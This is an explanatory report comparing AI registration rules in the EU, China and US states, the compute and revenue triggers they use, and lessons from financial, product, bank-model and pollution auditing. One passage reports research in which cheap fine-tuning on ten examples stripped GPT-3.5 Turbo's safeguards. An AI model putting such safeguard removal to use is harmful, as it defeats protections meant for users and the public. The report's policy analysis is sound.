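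The public can see less of the systems that can harm people most. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section closed to the public, according to *Art 49*, an online copy of the provision. Even there, providers leave out the description of the data and logic, the certificate and the instructions. This secrecy protects police methods from people trying to evade them, but it also stops journalists and campaigners from checking these entries the way the Bennett Institute's tracker checks clinical trials.

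#### Systems that providers judge not high-risk

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a system for a listed use is not high-risk, on the grounds that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This can apply to a program that performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, looks for deviations in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares material for a later assessment. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but the tool that scores applicants could not, because it profiles people and systems for listed uses that do so are always high-risk.

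A provider that relies on Article 6(3) avoids the main duties for high-risk systems, so it has an incentive to interpret the exception broadly. It must still register the system, which gives authorities a list of exemption claims they may want to check. Without registration, an authority would have to find the product before it could question the provider's reasoning.

Companies objected to registering systems that the law treats as low-risk. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), which argued on behalf of European AI companies, called this registration unnecessary. The European Commission agreed and in November 2025 proposed to abolish the requirement. It reasoned that registration would place an excessive burden on providers of these systems, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

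The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the duty to register these systems and describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. It removed two items from the form: a short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the member states where it is available. Both items appear in Statewatch's *Annex II*, a copy of the earlier list. Providers must still name the condition in Article 6(3) on which they rely.

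The argument that the form burdened providers was weak, because the form was short and providers must write the full assessment anyway and show it to national authorities on request. Removing the summary spared them perhaps a paragraph of writing and removed the item most useful to outsiders. For example, a campaigner will be able to see that a vendor describes its hiring tool as "preparatory", but not why the vendor thinks the tool's output has so little effect on who gets the job.

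#### New dates and old systems

The Digital Omnibus also delayed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The delay covers the classification rules and most of the duties, but not the registration duty in Article 49. In practice that duty depends on the classification rules, so it should have little effect on the CV tool before December 2027.

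Even then, the database will be incomplete. The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market on the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. If the vendor starts selling its CV tool in November 2027 and does not change the design, it can keep selling identical copies without registering. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Early counts of high-risk systems in the database will therefore be too low, and vendors may put off improvements that would bring an old product under the rules.

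### Models: notification in the EU

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The provider must notify the Commission's AI Office without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the provider learning that it will. The Commission publishes a list of these models.

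Computing power is a first filter for classifying models, and both providers and the Commission can try to correct the result with better evidence. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* explains that a provider may argue that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

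The AI Office has had power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness. A provider that ignores them can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that maximum is far more than a year of New York's daily penalties.

The two EU records are hard to link. Suppose 50 vendors build hiring tools on the same general-purpose model, and researchers discover that the model gives lower scores to applicants with foreign degrees. The AI Office would have a record of the model, and the database would have an entry for each tool, but Annex VIII has no field for the name of the underlying model. Officials would have to work out which tools were affected from the general descriptions in the entries or ask each vendor.

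### Services: China's filings

China has used filings more than the EU or the US states have. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. They state the algorithm's type and field of use and submit a self-assessment. The agency publishes part of each filing.

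China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, added a security assessment for generative AI services offered to the public. Companies normally complete the process before launch, and officials can test the service and demand changes, so the "filing" works much like a licence. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the sampled answers are acceptable. Much of the testing concerns political content, so a completed filing is weak evidence that a service treats consumers fairly or could not help cause a catastrophe.

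The agency reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. A regulator can therefore examine hundreds of services, at least if it has enough staff and companies cannot launch without its consent.

Applications that use an already filed model follow a simpler local procedure, and 105 had done so by the end of 2024. Their operators must display the model's name and filing number. Officials who find a fault in a model can therefore trace at least some of the products built on it, which the EU's database does not make easy.

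### Whether organisations report their own AI

All these registers depend on organisations reporting accurately about themselves. Governments have tried self-reporting for their own AI, and auditors have checked the results.

A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the lists in *Artificial Intelligence: Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave complete information on every use. The other 15 left out required items or made mistakes, and two listed programs that they later decided were not AI.

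The Netherlands Court of Audit found a larger gap in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). It asked 70 public bodies about their AI and counted 433 systems, only 5% of which appeared in the public algorithm register. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Registration was not yet a general legal duty, so a compulsory register should list more than 5% of systems. But the auditors found the missing systems only by asking the bodies directly, and the bodies could have left systems out of those answers too.

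These were public bodies with little money at stake. A company could save a good deal of money by wrongly deciding that its hiring tool is not high-risk. Many of the mistakes in the American lists probably came from honest confusion about what counts as AI, which clearer definitions could reduce. They would not help with a vendor that understands Article 6(3) but misapplies it in the hope that nobody will check. ECHA's experience with chemical dossiers suggests that regulators should plan from the start to check a sample.

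### Comparing the triggers

The table applies four possible triggers to the small vendor's CV tool and to the frontier model.

| Trigger | CV tool | Frontier model | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 operations | Misses it | Catches it | Efficient, distilled or lightly modified models |
| Revenue above $500 million | Misses it, because the vendor is small | Catches it only if the developer earns enough | Well-funded developers with few sales |
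| Field of use, such as hiring | Catches it | Misses it, unless the developer offers it for a listed use | General-purpose models and harmful uses not on the list |
| Dangerous capability, such as expert help with weapons | Misses it | Catches it if tests reveal the capability | Abilities that nobody tested or that tests failed to reveal |

No registration trigger reliably covers both CV-screening tools and frontier models. Field of use suits a CV-screening tool because the harm depends on what employers do with its scores. The vendor also knows the field before the first sale and can't easily hide it from customers. For a frontier model, intended use is a poor basis for requiring registration, because the worst use may be one that the developer forbids and learns about only afterwards.

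Capability is the criterion closest to what lawmakers fear from a frontier model, but it is the hardest to establish. The developer must test for it, usually after spending most of the training budget, and officials must trust that the tests were thorough. A developer that tested less thoroughly for dangerous abilities would be less likely to have to register, which discourages careful testing. Capability is therefore more useful for adding models to a register than for deciding which developers must report in the first place.

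Revenue shows whether a company can afford compliance, but it is a poor measure of danger. New York's original act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That test would have covered a laboratory with rich investors and no customers. The 2026 amendment replaced it with a test of revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. A start-up owned by a technology giant is still covered, but an independent laboratory could train a frontier model and enter the register only a year after its sales passed $500 million.

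#### Efficiency gains

Training compute has a practical advantage, which is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. The usual approximation is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a model released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

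6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

This is above the EU's threshold and below the US states' threshold. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 on most of its tests. A compute threshold set to cover Llama 3.1 would have missed a stronger model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

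This was an unusually large jump for five months, but the general trend is in the same direction. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, performance that took C operations at the start would take C × 2^(−t/8) after t months, so a requirement of 10^26 operations would fall to about 4.4 × 10^24 after three years. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from five to 14 months, which puts the three-year reduction between about 150-fold and sixfold.

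Cheaper hardware and larger budgets bring more models over a fixed threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but that about 30 are projected to by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU has reached this problem sooner because its threshold is lower. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU threshold dates from 2023 and that tens of models should soon exceed it. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update it, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not promised to.

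Changing the threshold cannot solve both problems, because a higher one keeps the register short but leaves out more capable models as efficiency improves, while a lower one includes those models along with many harmless ones. The EU can at least adjust its threshold without passing a new law, and it can also use other evidence. Its Joint Research Centre has published studies of compute, safety benchmarks and a model's reach as ways of identifying systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

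There is still a good case for using compute as a first filter, because a new dangerous ability will often appear in one of the largest models before it appears in smaller ones. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute on roughly these grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, as a way of deciding which models deserve closer examination. Missing the later, smaller models is tolerable if the register is meant to warn officials of new abilities. It is a serious fault if the register is meant to find every model that could help someone build a weapon, because the last developer to acquire the ability may also be the least careful.

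#### Distillation and fine-tuning

Developers can also transfer abilities from one model to another through distillation, in which they train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amended act dropped that clause, so a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if it passes the ordinary threshold of 10^26 operations.

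Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, raises a similar difficulty. New York adds the compute a developer later uses for fine-tuning to the compute used in the original training, so a company can't avoid the threshold by training a model to just below it and finishing the training in a separate stage. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that downloads another developer's frontier model and uses only 10^22 operations to alter it therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

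The EU reaches much the same result with a compute threshold. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25, which is thousands of times more than a modification using 10^22 operations.

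Small modifications can make a model much less safe. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, largely removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Registering everyone who fine-tunes a model would not be sensible, because far too many people do it and most do nothing dangerous. Regulators could more easily ask the original developer, before it releases a model for download, what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

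The number of developers that must register also depends on whether a law requires all of its triggers or only one. New York and Illinois require a developer to pass both the compute and revenue thresholds, which keeps their registers very short. For example, a company with a 2 × 10^26-operation model and $200 million in revenue does not have to register in either state. In the EU, either a listed use or a large amount of compute triggers a reporting duty, so the CV tool and the frontier model are both recorded, though in separate places and with different information.

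## What an audit standard requires of an auditor

Organisations that report on their own AI leave things out, as the American and Dutch inventories showed. An auditor can check such reports, but not every outside opinion is an audit. If an expert tries a chatbot for an afternoon and calls it safe, readers don't know what the expert meant by "safe", how thorough the test was or how sure the expert is. An audit standard sets in advance the subject, the criterion, the evidence the auditor must gather, the confidence the auditor must reach and the form of the conclusion, so that people who never saw the evidence can rely on the result.

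| Subject | Criterion | Main evidence | Conclusion | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's accounts | Accounting rules | Records, samples, letters from banks and customers | Opinion on whether the accounts are fair | Investors and lenders |
| Its financial controls | A published framework for controls | Tests of the controls | Opinion on whether they work | Investors |
| Children's products (US) | Legal limits, such as 100 parts per million of lead | Laboratory tests of samples | Test report | The manufacturer and the regulator |
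| Riskier medical devices (EU) | Legal safety requirements | Design files, clinical data, factory visits | Certificate | Regulators and hospitals |
| Bank models | Fitness for the intended use | Review of the theory, comparison with outcomes | Advice to approve, restrict or change the model | The bank's managers and board |

### Accounts

The auditor of a company's accounts first decides how large an error must be to matter to an investor. This threshold is called materiality, and a common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit. For a manufacturer that earns $100 million before tax, materiality would be $5 million. If customers owe the manufacturer $200 million, the auditor might tolerate an error of only $4 million in that amount, because small errors in several accounts can add up.

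Checking every debt would cost too much, so the auditor takes a sample. In one common method every dollar has the same chance of selection, which makes a $1 million invoice a thousand times likelier to come up than a $1,000 one. The auditor then writes to the customers to confirm that they owe the money. If the sample contains no errors, the number of dollars the auditor needs to draw is roughly

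n ≈ ln(1/β) × B/T,

where B is the recorded total, T the tolerable error and β the accepted risk of missing an error of that size. With β at 5%, n is about 3 × 50, or 150. If $4 million of the debts were fictitious, 2% of the total, the chance of drawing 150 genuine dollars would be 0.98^150, just under 5%.

The auditor can take a smaller sample if the company's own checks are good. Overall audit risk is the probability that the accounts contain a material error multiplied by the probability that the auditor's tests miss it. If the auditor estimates the probability of a material error at one half, the tests can have a 10% chance of missing it while overall risk stays at 5%, and the sample falls to about 115. However, the estimate of one half is a professional judgement, so the result is no more precise than that estimate.

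Auditors call the resulting level of confidence "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute. The formula does not account for a customer who colludes in a fraud by confirming a false debt. Sampling also requires a complete list of similar items to draw from, and the auditor of a chatbot has no list of everything users might type.

The auditor's opinion takes one of four forms. An unqualified opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects, and a qualified one means they are fair except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means they are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion, usually for lack of evidence. In none of these does the auditor judge whether the company is well run. A bank that lends recklessly can receive an unqualified opinion if it reports its loans correctly, although the auditor must add a warning if there is substantial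 doubt that the bank will survive another year.

### Financial controls

After accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the company's controls over financial reporting, and section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to evaluate them separately, as Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* explains. A typical control is a rule that the clerk who adds a supplier to the system may not also approve payments to that supplier.

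The auditor begins with the accounts where a material error is most likely and finds the controls that should prevent it. For each important control, the auditor asks whether it would work if staff followed it, and then whether they did. A "material weakness" is a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error going unprevented or undetected. One material weakness at the end of the year is enough for an adverse opinion on the controls, even if every figure in the accounts is correct.

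This makes the section 404 audit a closer precedent for AI safety than the audit of accounts, because the auditor can report a dangerous gap before anything has gone wrong. Illinois borrowed part of the idea when it required auditors of frontier developers to assess internal controls. But accountants have the advantage of knowing in detail what a false entry looks like and how one gets into the books.

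The audit is also expensive, and lawmakers have always exempted some companies. It now applies to companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $75 million, with exceptions for young and low-revenue companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit it to companies with at least $2 billion in such shares and five years of filed reports. About 81% of reporting companies would then be exempt, but they account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, cites an SEC estimate that about 60% of the companies now subject to the audit would no longer need it.

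Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that Congress meant such relief as a temporary concession to new companies, and that the proposal would make it the permanent default. The SEC's trigger fits the aim of protecting most of the money investors have at stake, but it would do little for someone whose savings are in a small company with bad controls.

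### Products

For most products sold in the EU, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing before sale that a product meets legal safety requirements. The manufacturer tests the product, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to look at the file unless an authority asks for it. This self-declaration is cheap enough to cover millions of products, but careless manufacturers can also sign the declaration.

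US law demands more for products designed mainly for children of 12 or younger. The manufacturer or importer must send samples to an outside laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, then certify the product based on the results. It must test again after any material change and normally at least once a year, though it can test less often if it has an approved kind of testing programme of its own. The laboratory must be accredited, meaning that a specialist body has checked its staff, equipment and methods against an international standard for testing laboratories. The laboratory examines only the samples it receives, so a manufacturer that quietly changes its paint supplier after the test could still sell toys with too much lead.

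For riskier products, EU law requires assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. A company may itself declare that a tongue depressor conforms, but for a pacemaker a notified body must examine the design, including the clinical evidence, and inspect the company's quality system. This inspection addresses the problem of the changed paint because it covers how the company chooses suppliers and controls changes. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, also requires the notified body to return at least once a year, make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and reassess the device before renewing a certificate, which lasts no more than five years.

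### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses. They have these models checked by experts who did not build them, a process called validation. Validation is usually not a third-party audit, because most validators work for the bank. It is still a useful comparison for AI, because validators must judge whether a model is good enough for its purpose.

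The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other banking agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 US guidance on validation, known as SR 11-7. It divides validation into three parts. Validators examine whether the model's theory, assumptions and data make sense. They compare its predictions with what happened. For example, if the model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default, they check whether about 2% did. They also keep monitoring the model, because one that worked last year can fail when the economy changes. Validation generally comes before the model's first use.

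The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which requires experts with enough knowledge to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Banks need not follow the guidance, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can act, however, if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), but KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on both.

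The British equivalent covers more kinds of model. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition includes models with qualitative output, and the regulator explained in *PS6/23* (2023) that it wanted to cover systems that recommend products to customers. Validators must not have a stake in whether the bank approves a model, and they report to different managers from the people who built it. The regulator amended the document in April 2026, but only to clarify that the principles are not conditions for permission to use internal models (*LIAF01/26*, 2026).

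Validators may find generative AI hard to assess even where the principles apply. At meetings the Bank of England held in late 2025, several participants from financial firms said that their usual approach, which emphasises understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as such systems spread. They wanted more testing and monitoring of results, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). That could work well for a lending model that produces thousands of outcomes a year. But there are no outcomes to compare for a disaster that has never happened, so validators would lose their understanding of the model without gaining much evidence.

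### Compliance and adequacy

SS1/23 expects British banks' internal auditors to check that staff follow the bank's policies on models and that the controls are adequate for the level of risk.

A worked example from engineering shows how a firm can pass one audit and fail the other. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to find flaws in X-rays of welds. It was right on 231 of 246 test images, or 94%, but it classified two of the 64 cracked welds as sound. The researchers compared three methods: having an inspector check every image, at £350 each; using the classifier alone; and combining the two, with an inspector checking only the welds that the classifier flags for the two most serious kinds of flaw, one of which is cracking.

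Suppose a construction firm adopts the combined method. Its safety plan says that the classifier must be at least 90% accurate on at least 200 test images, and that an inspector must check every weld flagged as serious. The compliance auditor reads the test results and the inspector's log, finds that the firm met both requirements, and passes it.

An adequacy auditor would ask about the cracked welds that the classifier misses, because no inspector sees them. By the paper's figures, an unrepaired crack costs about £49,000 on average. Its other figures imply that the combined method costs about £306 less than full inspection on each sound weld and about £2,090 more on each cracked one. If cracks are the only flaw, the combined method costs less overall only where more than 87.2% of welds are sound.

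On a site with 1,000 welds, 950 of them sound, the firm saves about £186,000 by using the combined method. If only 800 are sound, the combined method creates about £174,000 more in expected costs than full inspection would, and the firm fails the adequacy audit. The compliance audit has the same result on both sites, because the plan includes no estimate of how many welds are likely to be cracked.

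The calculation assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, and it makes the classifier look worse than it is. But British safety law requires firms to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (the ALARP of the title), which means reducing them until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A firm might therefore have to pay for full inspection even on the better site.

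Adequacy audits are more informative than compliance audits, but they require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a private auditor has no special authority to decide that for the public. Lawmakers can decide it instead. Congress did so when it limited lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and laboratories now only need to check compliance. A compliance audit is enough if the rule is good. But a frontier developer writes much of the rule itself in its safety plan, and nobody yet has a numerical limit for AI risk as well founded as the one for lead.

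### What auditors need first

An auditor can't measure a firm against a criterion that has several conflicting meanings. Guha and colleagues point out that fairness has more than one mathematical definition, some of which cannot all hold at once. Suppose a given score from the CV tool means the same chance of doing the job well for men and women. If a larger share of the male applicants are suitable, an imperfect tool will generally still have different error rates for the two groups. One auditor could then call the tool fair and another unfair, without either making an arithmetic mistake. The law or the standard therefore has to specify the definition before the audit starts.

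Auditors also need access to the evidence, and a way to respond if the firm refuses it. A financial auditor who can't see the books can disclaim an opinion, and the SEC does not normally accept accounts with a disclaimer. A listed company therefore has a strong reason to open its books. A notified body can similarly withhold a certificate. Bank validators have less power over outside suppliers. The Federal Reserve notes that banks may not receive the code, data or methods behind a model they buy. They then have to rely more on the model's results.

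*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors interview staff and see training processes, governance records and the inner workings of models. Frontier developers can fairly object that their secrets are valuable and sometimes dangerous. The most sensitive material could go to a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The paper also proposes that auditors choose their own tests, because a developer could leave out those its model would fail.

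Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful. Under US securities law, investors who lose money on newly issued shares can sue an auditor who approved false accounts for the offering, and to avoid liability the auditor must show that it investigated reasonably. But Shavell's judgment-proof problem applies to auditors too, since an audit firm with $50 million in assets could not pay for a catastrophe. Unlimited liability might also leave nobody willing to audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice. Auditors would then still have some reason to be careful, provided somebody independent defines good practice.

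Until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the accountants' professional body wrote the standards for auditing American listed companies. The Act gave the task to a new non-profit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which also inspects audit firms and can punish them. The SEC appoints the board's five members, no more than two of whom may be certified public accountants, and must approve its standards. Most of the board's money comes from fees that the law imposes on listed companies, so neither they nor the audit firms can cut its budget by refusing to pay.

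Audit firms still influence the board. In 2024 it adopted a standard on how firms must control the quality of their own work, which would have required the largest firms to bring in at least one outsider to exercise independent judgement on their quality systems. *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* (Ho) reports that the board removed that requirement in September 2026 after complaints about cost and practicality. The SEC approved the change in November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The firms may have been right about the cost, but the board removed an outside check on the same firms that had objected to it.

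The United States has no equivalent body for AI. In 2024, Guha and colleagues found no federal agency with the position and resources to audit AI. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit, modelled on the PCAOB, that would write standards for the government to approve and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Staffing it may be the main difficulty, because much of the expertise is inside the frontier developers. A standard-setter that borrows developers' staff, or whose own staff expect to work for developers later, could be legally independent but still rely on those companies for its knowledge.

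## Whether auditors report truthfully on firms that pay them

An audit standard specifies what an auditor should examine, but the auditor may have reasons not to report what it finds. In most audits, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. An auditor that writes a harsh report can therefore lose a client. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result of an AI audit, but an auditor paid a flat fee still hopes to be rehired the next year.

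An auditor also has a reputation to protect. A company with honest accounts benefits from a strict auditor because investors trust the result, so an audit firm known for approving bad accounts may lose such clients. But a company with something to hide wants a lenient auditor and is willing to pay for one.

Not every bad audit comes from this conflict of interest. An audit can miss a danger in three ways, and they need different remedies.

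| Failure | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor lied | It knew the truth, or knew that it had not checked, and reported otherwise | Changing who chooses and pays the auditor; rechecking its work; punishing false reports |
| The auditor did not look | It reported honestly on evidence that could not reveal the problem | Surprise visits, compulsory samples, access to records, better training |
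| Nobody asked the relevant question | The audit covered the wrong subject or relied on a wrong assumption | A different standard or a wider scope |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditors lie comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

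The scheme already had many of the usual safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row. The board could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Yet the board, the auditors and the plants all agreed the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

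Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that seemed to fall under the audit rules. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
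- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- engineering colleges measured 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same plants.

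Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that the plant complied with the limit. The auditors' readings differed most from the colleges' for dust from boilers. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Auditors who invent a reading seem to choose one that passes without looking suspiciously low.

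The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to between five and six in every hundred readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more truthfully under different incentives, not from honest firms volunteering for the new system while dishonest ones stayed away.

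About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

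The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. This fits how the board punished plants. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. Accurate audits therefore gave the dirtiest plants a good reason to clean up, but gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to.

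Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each of the four parts separately, so they could not show which mattered most. The parts also depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still misreport if nobody rechecked the work, and rechecks would do less if plants could still look for a lenient auditor. Two of the parts have some evidence of their own. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, while it stayed flat at the other plants. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent recheck at one of those plants. Neither comparison was randomized, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

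The new system didn't get every plant to file an audit. About three in ten in each group filed none, and a plant that expects a bad report has the most reason not to file. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but the benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of pollution damage. They also warn that the colleges that recheck audits might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

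### Inspections of US audit firms

The United States took a milder approach after Enron. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the PCAOB reviews a selection of each audit firm's work. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and others at least every three years.

Investors seem to trust company accounts more as a result. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) measured how strongly share prices react when profits differ from analysts' forecasts. Investors who doubt the accounts should react less to the same news. The PCAOB introduced inspections in stages, so the study could compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors had not yet been. After inspections began, the reaction to a given surprise grew by almost 20%, so news that once moved a share price by 1% would now move it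 by nearly 1.2%. But this measures what investors believe, and they could be wrong about the auditors.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied the opinions on financial controls that section 404 requires. In their model, audit firms whose control audits drew little criticism from inspectors later gave adverse opinions to 2.0% of clients, compared with 5.2% for heavily criticised firms. Clients whose accounts really were wrong became more likely to receive an adverse opinion, which suggests that auditors were not just being harsher to please the inspectors. Fees also rose at the larger audit firms, which suggests that auditors were doing more work.

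PCAOB inspections are still a weaker check than the rechecks in Gujarat. Inspectors judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence and do not normally repeat the audit to see whether the opinion was right. They also do not choose audits at random, so their findings may not represent a firm's usual work. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that small firms with bad inspection reports did worse audits, but that the reports did not distinguish good from bad audits at the large firms the PCAOB inspects every year.

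The market also still punishes auditors for reporting bad news. *Don't make me look bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2019) studies the local offices of audit firms. For each additional adverse opinion on controls that an office issued, its number of clients grew 2.2% less over the next year and its fees grew 6.1% less. These figures leave out clients that received an adverse opinion and then left, so the slower growth came from companies the office had not criticised. Individual partners suffer too, especially when they criticise an important client, according to Thomson Reuters' *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners*.

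Auditors miss many weaknesses in companies' internal controls. DeFond and Lennox cite research showing that, among companies that later had to correct their accounts, only 32% had disclosed a related control weakness at the time. In *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka used the PCAOB's confidential data and found that a significant reason was that auditors had not identified the relevant controls to test. Having someone other than the client pay those auditors would not necessarily have fixed this.

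Inspections can also fail if the audit firm knows what the inspectors will check. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained secret lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Senior staff then had the files for some of those audits revised after the firm had issued its opinions, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). KPMG admitted the facts. The firm wanted the lists because earlier inspections had found many faults. The inspections did put pressure on the firm, but it responded by correcting the paperwork for the audits that inspectors would see.

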